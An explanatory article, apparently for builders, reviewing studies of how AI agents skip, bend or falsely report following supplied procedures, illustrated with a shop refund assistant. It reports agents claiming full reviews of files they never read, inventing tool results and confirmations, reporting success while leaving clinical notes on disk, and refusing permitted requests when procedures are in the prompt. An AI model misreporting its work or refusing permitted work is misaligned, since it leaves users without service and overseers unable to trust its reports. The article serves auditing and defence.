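Reasoning made ten of the twelve models guess more, usually by a wide margin. Qwen3.5-9B was the only clear exception. All twelve come from one developer, so other companies' models may behave differently. Still, a builder who can switch reasoning off should test the assistant with and without it.

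Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model to abstain can go wrong if the answerable questions come from one collection and the unanswerable ones from another. Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way, appeared to learn which collection a question came from. It answered 63% of questions from the first collection when the key fact was missing, and abstained on 62% of questions from the second when the fact was present. Training on each question both with and without the key fact reduced these errors to 18% and 8%.

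### From facts to definitions

A procedure can give an ordinary word a special meaning. Suppose the refund procedure defines "unused" as "with the seal unbroken", and a customer has unsealed her kettle but never switched it on. An assistant that uses the everyday meaning will call the kettle unused, and a polite, well-cited reply may not reveal the mistake.

Political scientists have the same problem when they use models to sort texts into categories. A codebook defines those categories for the people who label the texts. One codebook for news about Pakistan limits "riot" to violence between non-state groups, so a mob that attacks police counts as a "violent political demonstration". *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), since published in *Political Analysis*, introduces seven tests of whether a model follows such definitions.

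| Test | What the researchers do | What a model that follows the codebook should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Ask for a label | Use only labels in the codebook |
| 2. Definition recovery | Show it a definition copied from the codebook | Give the matching label |
| 3. Codebook examples | Show it the codebook's own examples | Label them as the codebook does |
| 4. Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Give the same labels as before |
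| 5. Exclusion | Add an exception to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, both or neither | Apply the exception only when both are there |
| 6. Generic labels | Rename the categories "LABEL_1" and so on | Still choose by definition |
| 7. Swapped labels | Give each definition another category's name | Follow the definition and ignore the name |

The fifth test uses a deliberately odd exception. The codebook says a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and the researchers add "And we also support elephants" to the text. A model has to classify the text correctly with and without the exception, and with and without the added sentence. This is strict, since a model that got each of the four combinations right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only 41% of the time.

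Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Three did well on the first three tests, so they could find and match a definition in the codebook. All four changed some labels when the order of the categories changed. The two models that went on to the last three tests did poorly on the exclusion test and lost accuracy when the category names were generic or swapped.

Individual errors show the same reliance on names. One model labelled a call for more education spending as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also gave the label "rally" to a text that used the word in its first sentence but described an event that met the definition of a demonstration.

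Swapping category names is a harsh test, because a person told that "riot" now means "assassination" would slip up too. Generic labels are fairer. A researcher who does swap names should also check which wrong answers the model gives. If it picks the name that fit before the swap, it is probably relying on what the names usually mean. If its errors are scattered, it may just be confused.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples raised one model's F1 score on the Pakistan texts from 0.53 to 0.82. But every training example for those texts came with the same codebook, so the model could have learned which texts get which labels without using the definitions. Checking this would require repeating the altered-codebook tests on the fine-tuned model.

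More recent studies suggest that newer models have the same problem. He (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, gave four open models a codebook for political events. Adding clear definitions, examples and rules for hard cases raised the average F1 from 0.457, with category names alone, to 0.633, so the models did use the extra text. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21% of the labels, and performance was low when category names no longer matched their definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) applies this swap to a codebook for party manifestos and also considers worked examples as a possible influence.

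A model's label can differ from a human's even when the model has followed the codebook correctly. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the codebook may not settle the case, or that the human label may be wrong by the codebook's own rules. If the shop's staff have always counted the 14 days from delivery, an assistant that correctly counts from purchase will disagree with some of their past decisions.

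The builder can apply the generic-label test to the refund desk by replacing "unused" with "Category A" throughout the procedure and leaving the definition unchanged. The assistant should make the same decision about the unsealed kettle under both versions. If it accepts the kettle as "unused" but not as "Category A", it was relying on the everyday meaning of "unused".

### Changing 14 days to 11

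To test the time limit, the builder makes a copy of the assistant and changes 14 days to 11 in its procedure. Few shops use an 11-day limit, so the assistant is unlikely to produce it from memory, but it is still believable. A limit of 200 days might look like a mistake, and the builder would then be testing how the assistant handles apparent mistakes.

The builder has to remove the old number everywhere it appears, including headings, worked examples and any other file the assistant can search. Otherwise the builder repeats the mistake made with the Olympics title. Each test also needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer of 14 days can make the assistant more likely to give the same answer again.

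The builder then asks how long customers have to return a kettle. A reply of 11 days shows that the assistant follows the text. A reply of 30 almost certainly comes from other shops' return policies. A reply of 14 could come from the model's memory or from a copy of the old rule that the builder missed, so it is worth searching the files before blaming the model.

Stating the new limit isn't the same as applying it, so the builder also needs some refund requests. If each is for £35 and has no earlier refund, the decisions should be:

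| Time since purchase | With a 14-day limit | With an 11-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Approve | Approve |
| 12 days | Approve | Refuse |
| 20 days | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the 12-day request tests whether the change had any effect. An assistant that says "11 days" and still approves the request has repeated the rule without applying it.

Next, the builder deletes the time limit. The assistant should then say that the procedure doesn't give one. If it followed the change to 11 but now invents a limit, it uses the document only when the answer is there.

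One run of each test isn't enough. Even 20 runs without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

If the assistant passes, the builder still doesn't know whether its original "14 days" came from the document, the model's memory or both. But the shop has learned that the assistant will probably follow the procedure when head office changes it, which is more useful to know.

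These edits don't show whether the assistant looks up the purchase date. To test that, the builder has to change the database and leave the procedure alone. The builder can send the toaster request twice, with the purchase recorded in the test database as 33 days old the first time and 12 days old the second. If the assistant refuses both requests, the date in the database isn't affecting its decision, even if it cites step 3 correctly.

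## How often models skip or bend a supplied procedure

Suppose the shop turns its refund procedure into a skill for an agent that also tracks parcels and handles complaints. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and description. When a customer writes that her new kettle has stopped working and she no longer wants it, the agent can fail in several ways.

| Stage | Failure at the refund desk |
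|---|---|
| Noticing that the skill applies | The agent treats the message as a complaint |
| Opening the file | It recognises a refund request but relies on what it knows about other shops |
| Carrying out the steps | It never checks for earlier refunds |
| Taking the right branch | It passes a 20-day-old purchase to a manager instead of refusing it |
| Keeping to the limits | It approves a £70 refund itself |
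| Adding nothing of its own | It offers a voucher, which the procedure doesn't mention |

A trace shows whether the agent opened the skill file. If the agent didn't, the trace may not show whether it overlooked the skill or chose not to use it, so researchers usually measure these two failures together.

### Opening the file

Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillEval*, installed popular skills for making slides, websites, posters, charts and reports, then sampled 100 tasks for each agent. On average, the agents opened the relevant skill file in about 48% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, opened it in only about 20%.

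Telling the agent to use the skill raised the average to 94%. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the skill file for fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, but for more than 95% of the slide tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model consults a skill when it predicts that the skill will help. This is plausible because the chart and report skills improved results by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale.

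A capable model can design a poster without help, but it can't guess the shop's £50 limit. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested requirements more like that limit. They paired 79 real skills with 177 tasks and scored only requirements that a strong model failed to meet without seeing the skill. They ran eight models in two harnesses (programs that give a model its tools and manage its context), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

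| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Requirements met once open, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Requirements met once open, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 60.6% | 83.6% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 62.5% | 96.6% | 49.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 59.2% | 86.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 59.0% | 68.4% | 30.4% |
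| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 63.8% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% | 57.1% |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the skill about a third as often as Claude Opus 4.8, but followed it equally well once it was open. A builder using GLM-5.1 there should work on getting the model to open the skill, while one using Claude Opus 4.8 has more to gain from improving how well the model follows it.

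Han and colleagues found that models used the right skill file less often when it was installed with nine others than when it was the only one. Increasing the total from 10 skills to 30 made little further difference. In most of the failures, the agent opened no skill at all, and it rarely chose the wrong one.

Putting the full text of a skill in the agent's starting instructions made models more likely to use it but barely changed how well they followed it. For example, moving a five-step refund procedure into those instructions should make an agent less likely to overlook it, but the agent may still skip the check for earlier refunds.

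Agents can also open a skill when they shouldn't. On 53 tasks that shared a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure, the models that followed skills best tended to open them unnecessarily more often. The test covered only six models, so the pattern may not hold more widely. At the refund desk, an agent making this mistake might ask for an order number from someone who only wants to know whether the shop sells kettles.

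### Skipping steps

Once the file was open, no model in either harness met more than 64% of the requirements on average. The share of runs that met every requirement must be lower, since many runs meet only some of them. The tasks had 4.8 requirements each on average. If a model met each of five requirements 64% of the time, independently, it would meet all five in only

$$0.64^5 \approx 0.11,$$

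or 11% of runs. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would raise that figure, but it can't exceed 64%.

These scores probably understate how much of an ordinary procedure a model follows, because Han and colleagues removed the steps that a model would take anyway. But the scores may also include requirements that models met by habit or luck, as when the refund assistant correctly refused the toaster claim without looking up the date. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that runs in which the model never opened the file still met about a third of the requirements.

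Ying and colleagues used a model judge to break skills into steps and compare the steps with the agents' traces. Agents that had read a skill still skipped steps and sometimes contradicted the procedure, even when they were told to use the skill.

Agents often omit a required tool call. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which covers areas such as calendars, finance and customer service, omitted calls accounted for 55% to 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. For DeepSeek V3.2 the share was 36% to 40%, and more of its failures came from choosing the wrong call or repeating one. *GuardianAgentBench* concludes that stronger models make too few calls and weaker ones make incorrect calls. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, because it was one of the weakest models tested but omitted calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. Omitted calls are also hard to notice, because software usually reports an error only when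 a call fails.

### Wrong branches and forbidden acts

A procedure's sentences depend on one another. In a refund procedure, for example, "Approve a refund of up to £50" applies only if the earlier checks have passed, and a manager's decision replaces the agent's for larger sums. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight types of such relations. It analyses about 4,500 public skills and reports that 70% of those scanned contained at least one.

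| Relation | Meaning | Example failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Something must happen first | Sends an email before approval |
| Postcondition | The job isn't finished until a follow-up is done | Leaves patients' files on disk |
| Constraint | An action is allowed only within a limit | Queries a database in a forbidden way |
| Conjunction | Several duties apply together | Updates one of two databases |
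| Fallback | A step applies only after a failure | Continues a release instead of undoing it |
| Exception | A condition changes the usual rule | Uses the emergency route when there is no emergency |
| Override | The stronger rule wins | Allows a bypass despite a critical fault |
| Conflict | Two instructions can't both hold | Edits files during a read-only review |

In one case, a skill required the agent to delete clinical notes and session files after processing them. The agent updated the upload program and reported success, but left the notes and a summary on disk. A user who read only the reply would have had no reason to suspect a privacy breach.

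Chen and colleagues built 86 test cases, each with a realistic request and a small set of files, and ran them with six models in Codex and Claude Code. In the worst results, 70% of outcomes were unsafe. The researchers selected relations whose violation would do serious harm and put mild pressure in some requests, such as "unblock this", so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

The grading also leans towards finding violations. In a separate check, 37.5% of runs produced evidence of both safe and unsafe behaviour, and the grader counts such runs as unsafe. Chen and colleagues defend this by arguing that evidence of a violation usually comes from commands and changed files, while evidence of safe behaviour more often comes from text. That seems right for a shop too, since a refund that has already gone out matters more than a sentence promising to check with a manager.

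A checklist cut violations by 63% on the cases it targeted, with the skill and the request unchanged. A program listed the relations in each skill, and the agent had to identify the limits and exceptions before starting, then confirm at the end that it had respected them. The refund desk's checklist could include "no decision before the purchase date comes back" and "no approval above £50".

Longer procedures with many branches need separate tests. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, contains 397 test cases built from 23 business procedures. It divides tasks into wide ones, which offer many options at one point, and deep ones, which require a long chain of decisions. A refund desk with 40 reason codes would resemble a wide task, and one where each answer determines the next question a deep task.

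Han and colleagues scored forbidden acts separately and found that models generally avoided them more reliably than they completed required steps, partly because an agent that does very little breaks few prohibitions. In Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 respected 58% of prohibitions across all runs but only 46% in the runs where it had opened the skill. The exception was skills for security and compliance, where models completed the required steps reasonably well and broke prohibitions most often.

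### Reading a skill and getting worse

Opening a skill doesn't guarantee a better result. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave 17 models each programming task twice, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. For tasks where the model searched and received a skill, they calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{b-c}{n},$$

where $b$ is the number of tasks that were wrong without skills and right with them, $c$ the number that went the other way, and $n$ the number of tasks on which the model received a skill. If an assistant retrieved a skill for 40 requests, got three more right because of it and seven more wrong, the effect would be −10 percentage points.

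The table shows this effect, in percentage points, for some of the models on three samples of 80 tasks.

| Model | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | +7.0 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.2 | −2.0 | +7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.5 | −3.4 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9.1 | −15.4 | −23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −15.6 | −15.9 | −22.2 |

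In the first sample, DeepSeek V3.2 would have done better without a skill on the tasks where it retrieved one. Simply comparing those tasks with the others would have hidden this harm, because the model's success rate was 31.6 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved a skill. The model chose when to search, so the two groups of tasks differed from the start.

Cho and Park then replaced the skills with other text for the two models that showed the sharpest contrast. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.9 points with the real skills, 15.1 with irrelevant ones and 10.2 with meaningless filler. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 17.9, 15.4 and 5.0 points respectively. These models apparently gained nothing from the skills' content, and some of the harm probably came just from searching and receiving extra text.

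When a model went from right to wrong after retrieving a skill, its answer most often showed no sign that it had used the skill. DeepSeek V3.2 also sometimes left fragments of the search tool's output in its answer. Both models are old for late 2026 and could already solve many of these short tasks unaided. The results are a good reason to test the same requests with and without a refund skill, though they don't show that the skill would make an assistant worse.

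### Business procedures and newer models

Many companies want agents to follow their standard operating procedures. For *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) had industry experts write 12 such procedures for jobs such as aircraft inspection, patient intake and the handling of dangerous goods. AI models generated the accompanying tools and data, and people checked them. This produced 2,411 tasks, but *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts 2,163 tasks in 14 domains in the public release, so a reported score may refer to either version.

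The procedures include the kinds of flaws found in real ones. Nandi and colleagues cite a real patient-registration procedure that requires staff to verify insurance at two different steps, without explaining how to do it or why it appears twice. Experienced staff may know the reason, but a model can rely only on the text.

Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks correctly, compared with 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nandi and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't guaranteed to perform better and that companies should test upgrades before adopting them. The advice is sound, but this comparison is weak evidence about whether newer models are better, because Opus was Anthropic's larger and more expensive line and Sonnet was its mid-sized one.

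By contrast, *Claw-Eval* (2026), a more recent and broader test of agents, found that three new models all did better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75.2% of tasks in all three of its attempts, up from 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share solved at least once rose more, from 80.8% to 91.3%. The share solved in all three attempts is the relevant figure for a shop, which needs the agent to handle every customer correctly.

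How a model is connected to its tools can matter more than the model's age. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus succeeded 45% of the time when it called tools directly, and 97% when it used ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. It completed every run in both set-ups, so crashes don't explain the gap. The best result for each procedure ranged from 57% to 100%, and no combination of model and set-up was best for every procedure.

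Models also do better at following a procedure when they have fewer unnecessary tools. A refund agent, for example, probably doesn't need the shop's marketing software. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, tested older models on procedures for places such as banks and libraries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 49% with the full list of tools to 73% with a list selected for the task.

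SOP-Bench's success rate depends on the final output. It therefore can't show how many correct answers came from models that skipped the prescribed checks.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer. They looked for such runs in τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The benchmark's score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

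They count a run as successful only if it passes the original test and six further checks:

- the agent's actions complied with the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls;
- it reported data correctly;
- it respected the customer's wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions.

Each check scores 1 or 0, and the software multiplies the scores, so a run that fails any check scores 0. For example, an agent that issues an unauthorised refund scores 0, however fast or polite it is.

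| Model and setting | Original success rate | After the six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on the shop tasks under the original score but fell well behind it with the checks added. GPT-5 solved 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when all four also had to pass the checks.

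These figures include successes in which the agent took no forbidden action. In the airline setting, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Many of the others were unsupported statements, such as an invented policy or a wrong flight detail. A run can therefore be corrupt because of what the agent said, even if it carried out every step. GPT-5 also often agreed to do something and then never made the tool call.

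The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, so any leniency towards its own answers would have lowered its corrupt share. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. In one false alarm, the judge had objected to "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable". They didn't report a similar review of the runs that passed, so the judge may have missed violations.

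τ-bench has faults of its own. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which gave the agent no chance to act. Some of those runs counted as successes by accident. Some tasks also failed to allow for legitimate alternatives.

Under a yes-or-no gate, a slightly wrong description of the policy fails a run just as a refund to the wrong person does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. For example, the refund desk could fail any run that skips the date check, but only record a clumsy summary of the rules for someone to review.

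### Is a capable model right to depart from a poor procedure?

Some procedures make an agent's work worse when it follows them faithfully. One popular slide-making skill limits how much can go on each slide. Ying and colleagues found that this limit led agents to leave out content when the source was dense, and that decks made with the skill scored slightly lower on average than decks made without any skill (3.96 against 4.04 out of 5). A model that ignored the limit for a dense report would serve its user better. Runs with skills also used about three to five times as many tokens as runs without them.

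A model may not need a supplied procedure at all. In *SupChain-Bench*, Guan, Liu and Cao tested models on supply-chain work and found that tool calling was strongest and most consistent with their own framework, which writes its procedure as it goes. Skipping a supplied procedure is therefore not always a sign of a weak model.

But these findings don't show that models depart from procedures at the right times. The agent that left clinical notes on disk gained nothing by it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which a model had opened a skill with runs of the same model and task without any skills. Runs that followed the skill closely completed more of the task than those without skills, and runs that followed it poorly completed less. Han and colleagues suggest that a model that starts a prescribed method and then abandons it gets neither the required result nor the one it would have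 produced alone.

That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because a run that goes wrong for another reason, such as a broken tool, will score badly on both the procedure and the task. Still, the result gives a builder little reason to hope that an agent will keep the good steps and drop only the bad ones.

An agent may also think a step is pointless only because it doesn't know what the step is for. The check for earlier refunds might find nothing in 99 cases out of 100. An agent that judged the check by those cases would drop it, and then refund the hundredth customer twice. The shop's owner may know that such cases occur, but the procedure doesn't mention them.

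### When the procedure itself matters

For some work, only the result matters. If a shop's staff can judge a summer sale poster by looking at it, they needn't care whether the agent chose the colours before the headline. The shop can treat the skill as advice and judge it by whether the posters improve.

The refund desk needs the agent to follow the procedure, because the reply alone doesn't show whether the decision was right. To check it, someone would have to look up the purchase date and the earlier refunds, which was the agent's job. The shop may also have to explain a refusal to a customer, and "most people who say that are too late" is not an acceptable reason.

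In other cases, the step is part of what the organisation wants. Deleting clinical notes protects patients even though it doesn't change the summary the doctor receives. A manager's approval of a large refund has to come from the manager, so an agent that correctly predicts the manager's answer still doesn't have approval. Similarly, if researchers want to count riots as their codebook defines them, a model that uses its own definition, however sensible, has counted something else.

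An organisation can decide whether a step is mandatory by asking whether it would accept the same output knowing the agent had skipped it. If so, the step can be optional. If not, the skill should label the step as mandatory, and the agent's test should fail any run that skips it.

Most procedures contain both kinds of step. The refund skill could make the date check, the check for earlier refunds and the £50 limit mandatory, and leave the wording of the reply to the agent. It should also give the agent a way to object. If a step requires a date from a database that no longer exists, the agent should pass the case to staff and explain why. The customer then gets a proper decision, and the shop finds out that its procedure needs fixing.

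## Releasing steps one at a time and auditing the record

The refund assistant can end a case with a line such as "I have followed the refund procedure" whether or not it ran the checks, so requiring that line is the easiest but an unreliable way to find out whether it carries out its mandatory steps.

### What agents report about their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context, and the prompts did not pressure the models to finish or to hide anything. A file counted as read if the model saw even one line that occurred only in that file.

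In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The table shows the share of all runs for some of the models.

| Model | Read from every file | Missed files and admitted it | Missed files and didn't mention it | Missed files and claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
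| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

Agents also report actions and results that never happened. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota while cleaning up a mailbox and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation message that never appeared, and created calendar entries for the supposed booking. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), 75.8% of failures on a set of personal-app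 tasks came with a claim of success, counting only agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) proposes measuring this as the share of runs in which the model reports complying minus the share in which the tool log shows that it did. If the refund assistant reports a date check in 95 of 100 cases and the log shows a check in 70 of the 100, the gap is 25 percentage points. A shop should also compare the reports with the log case by case, because unreported checks in some cases would offset false reports in others and make the gap look smaller.

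Even a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, as Smyth and colleagues note, citing studies from 2023 and 2025. *Position* (2026) describes a way to test the reasoning. The researcher finds the factor given as decisive in the reasoning, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the refund assistant writes that it refused because the toaster was 33 days old, but still refuses when the record is changed to 12 days, its stated reason is wrong or incomplete.

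Written reasoning is still worth reading. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites research in which monitors that read a model's reasoning could far outperform those that saw only its actions and outputs. An auditor who read "this is probably too old, so I'll refuse" would know exactly where to look. But the auditor shouldn't accept "I checked the date" as proof that the assistant did.

### Giving the model one step at a time

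A builder can make steps harder to skip by giving the model only one at a time. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters compared two ways of giving four open-weight models the same business procedures. In one, the model's instructions contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to send back a record of what it had done and concluded before releasing the next.

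They ran 15,475 trials on 13 procedures from SOP-Bench, the collection of expert-written business procedures. To measure adherence, they listed the tools that each task should require and counted how many of them the model had called. If $N$ is the set of expected tools and $C$ the set that the model called, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}.$$

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. A correct answer with lower coverage is an ungrounded success. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that are both correct and adherent. Schabert and Peters left one procedure out of these measures because it has too many branches for the threshold to work.

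Ungrounded successes made up 2.1% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, when the instructions contained the whole procedure. The rate fell to 0.2% or 0.3% for all four models when they received one step at a time.

| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure | Adherent runs, step by step | Grounded accuracy, whole procedure | Grounded accuracy, step by step | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
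| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral, by far the smallest model, gained the most in grounded accuracy. It often lost track of a long procedure but could carry out a single step. Most of its gain came from answers that were already right and were now supported by the checks. Its total number of correct answers rose by an amount small enough that it could be chance. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

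Ungrounded correct answers were much more common than average in the procedure for verifying the identity of business customers. When the models had the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of their correct answers were ungrounded, depending on the model. The study's measure shows only that the model ran fewer than half of the prescribed checks for these answers, although the introduction describes them as reached without any.

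DeepSeek's results on that procedure show how misleading accuracy alone can be. It got 73 of 90 cases right with the whole procedure and 35 with one step at a time. But 36 of the 73 correct answers were ungrounded, leaving 37 supported by the checks, about the same as the 35 it got right one step at a time. Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54, while those supported by the checks rose from 37 to 54.

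Clearer instructions alone don't solve this. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with exact tool names, numerical thresholds and words such as "MUST". The model's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. When a procedure states its thresholds, a model can sometimes work out the answer from the request and skip the tools.

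### Costs and limits of step-by-step delivery

Running a procedure one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the software sent the whole conversation again at every step. Kimi's average run time rose from 37 seconds to 81. Storing the repeated text between steps, which many providers allow, would lower the cost.

A model that sees only the current step also can't look ahead. On a video-classification procedure with many branches, grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models. It rose by 39.8 points on a procedure for detecting faked web traffic, which models had often skipped before. The refund procedure has little branching, with one early exit at step 3, so releasing its steps one at a time should work well.

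Ungrounded successes fell partly because the design makes it hard for a model to finish without asking for each step. The measure is also loose, since it doesn't check the order of the calls, their inputs or whether the model used the results, and a run passes with half the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence was lower with step-by-step delivery for two models, falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

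That reversal is hard to interpret because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task needs. Inferring the list from successful runs with the whole procedure makes step-by-step delivery look worse, while inferring it from successful step-by-step runs makes it look better. The drop in ungrounded successes held for Ministral under every definition tested, but for the larger models it depended on the definition.

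The comparison also favours step-by-step delivery in some ways. Schabert and Peters corrected faulty procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for the test. The step-by-step version also had extra guidance, such as how to treat an empty result from a tool, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from withholding later steps.

Another weakness of the design is that the server releases the next step when the model reports that it has completed the current one, so the server still relies on the model's account of its own work. A shop copying the design can fix this by having its server release step 3 only after the order database has logged a query for the right order.

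The step records were useful for repairing procedures. In a pilot, a customer-service procedure scored 14 points lower with step-by-step delivery. The records showed that this was because the procedure tested whether to escalate a case before testing whether the case was already resolved. Reversing the order of those tests cut the gap to 4 points.

The records also revealed a fault in SOP-Bench itself. In a warehouse procedure, the barcode tool's result disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek received one step at a time, it followed the tool and scored 45%. When it received the whole procedure at once, it scored 57% because it ignored the tool and read the barcode status from the task's input data. Schabert and Peters excluded that procedure from the main test.

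### Auditing a refund trace

An auditor can check far more than the names of the tools. The first job is to turn the procedure into rules that a program can test against a trace. For an approved refund, they might be:

| Test | Rule for an approval |
|---|---|
| Presence | The trace contains a query for the purchase date and a query for earlier refunds |
| Order | Both queries come before the approval |
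| Inputs | Both queries and the approval use the customer's order number, and the amount is no more than £50 |
| Use of results | The purchase date is within 14 days, and the search for earlier refunds found none |

The audit needs separate rules for refusals. If a purchase is 20 days old, the procedure ends at step 3, so the assistant has no reason to look for earlier refunds. A program that required both queries in every case would flag correct refusals as errors.

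Now suppose a customer gives order number 4471 and asks for £35 back. The assistant replies that it has checked everything and issued the refund. The trace shows three calls:

| Call | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up purchase date | Order 4417 | Bought 9 days ago |
| Approve refund | Order 4471, £35 | Paid |
| Check earlier refunds | Order 4471 | None found |

The run includes every required call, so it would get full marks for coverage. But the assistant swapped two digits and looked up the wrong order, so it did not check the customer's own purchase, which could be a year old. It also checked for earlier refunds only after paying this one.

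The approval agrees with the date that came back, so the run passes that part of the last test. This is only weak evidence that the assistant used the date, because an assistant that approved everything would produce the same trace. The builder can settle this by changing the date in a test database, as with the toaster.

The trace has to come from the shop's software. In another *AgentDecept* case, GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool results and return numbers after its real calls failed. An auditor who relied on the model's summary of its calls would have seen a record that looked complete and convincing.

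### Rules that a program enforces

Software can apply such rules to old traces or check each call before it runs. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a system, ContrAgent, that does both. It writes each rule in a logic that can refer to earlier and later events. The rule that the date query must come before any approval looks like this:

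$$(\neg\,\text{approve}\;\; U\;\; \text{date query}) \;\lor\; G\,\neg\,\text{approve}.$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", $U$ means "until", $\lor$ means "or" and $G$ means "always". In words, either no approval happens until a date query has happened, or no approval ever happens. Other rules can limit an amount or count how often the agent has called a tool. If a proposed call would break a rule, the program blocks it and returns instructions to the model on what to do first.

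Xiao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, the set of procedures for places such as banks and libraries.

| Set-up | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent's rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

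With the procedure in its prompt, the model refused many requests it should have accepted, and did so more often as procedures grew longer. The second model was even stricter. The rules blocked nearly every forbidden request and had little effect on permitted ones. With a weaker Gemini model, the share of forbidden requests blocked fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, while the rules still blocked 98%. A current leading model would probably follow the prompt better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so the rules' advantage may be smaller now. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

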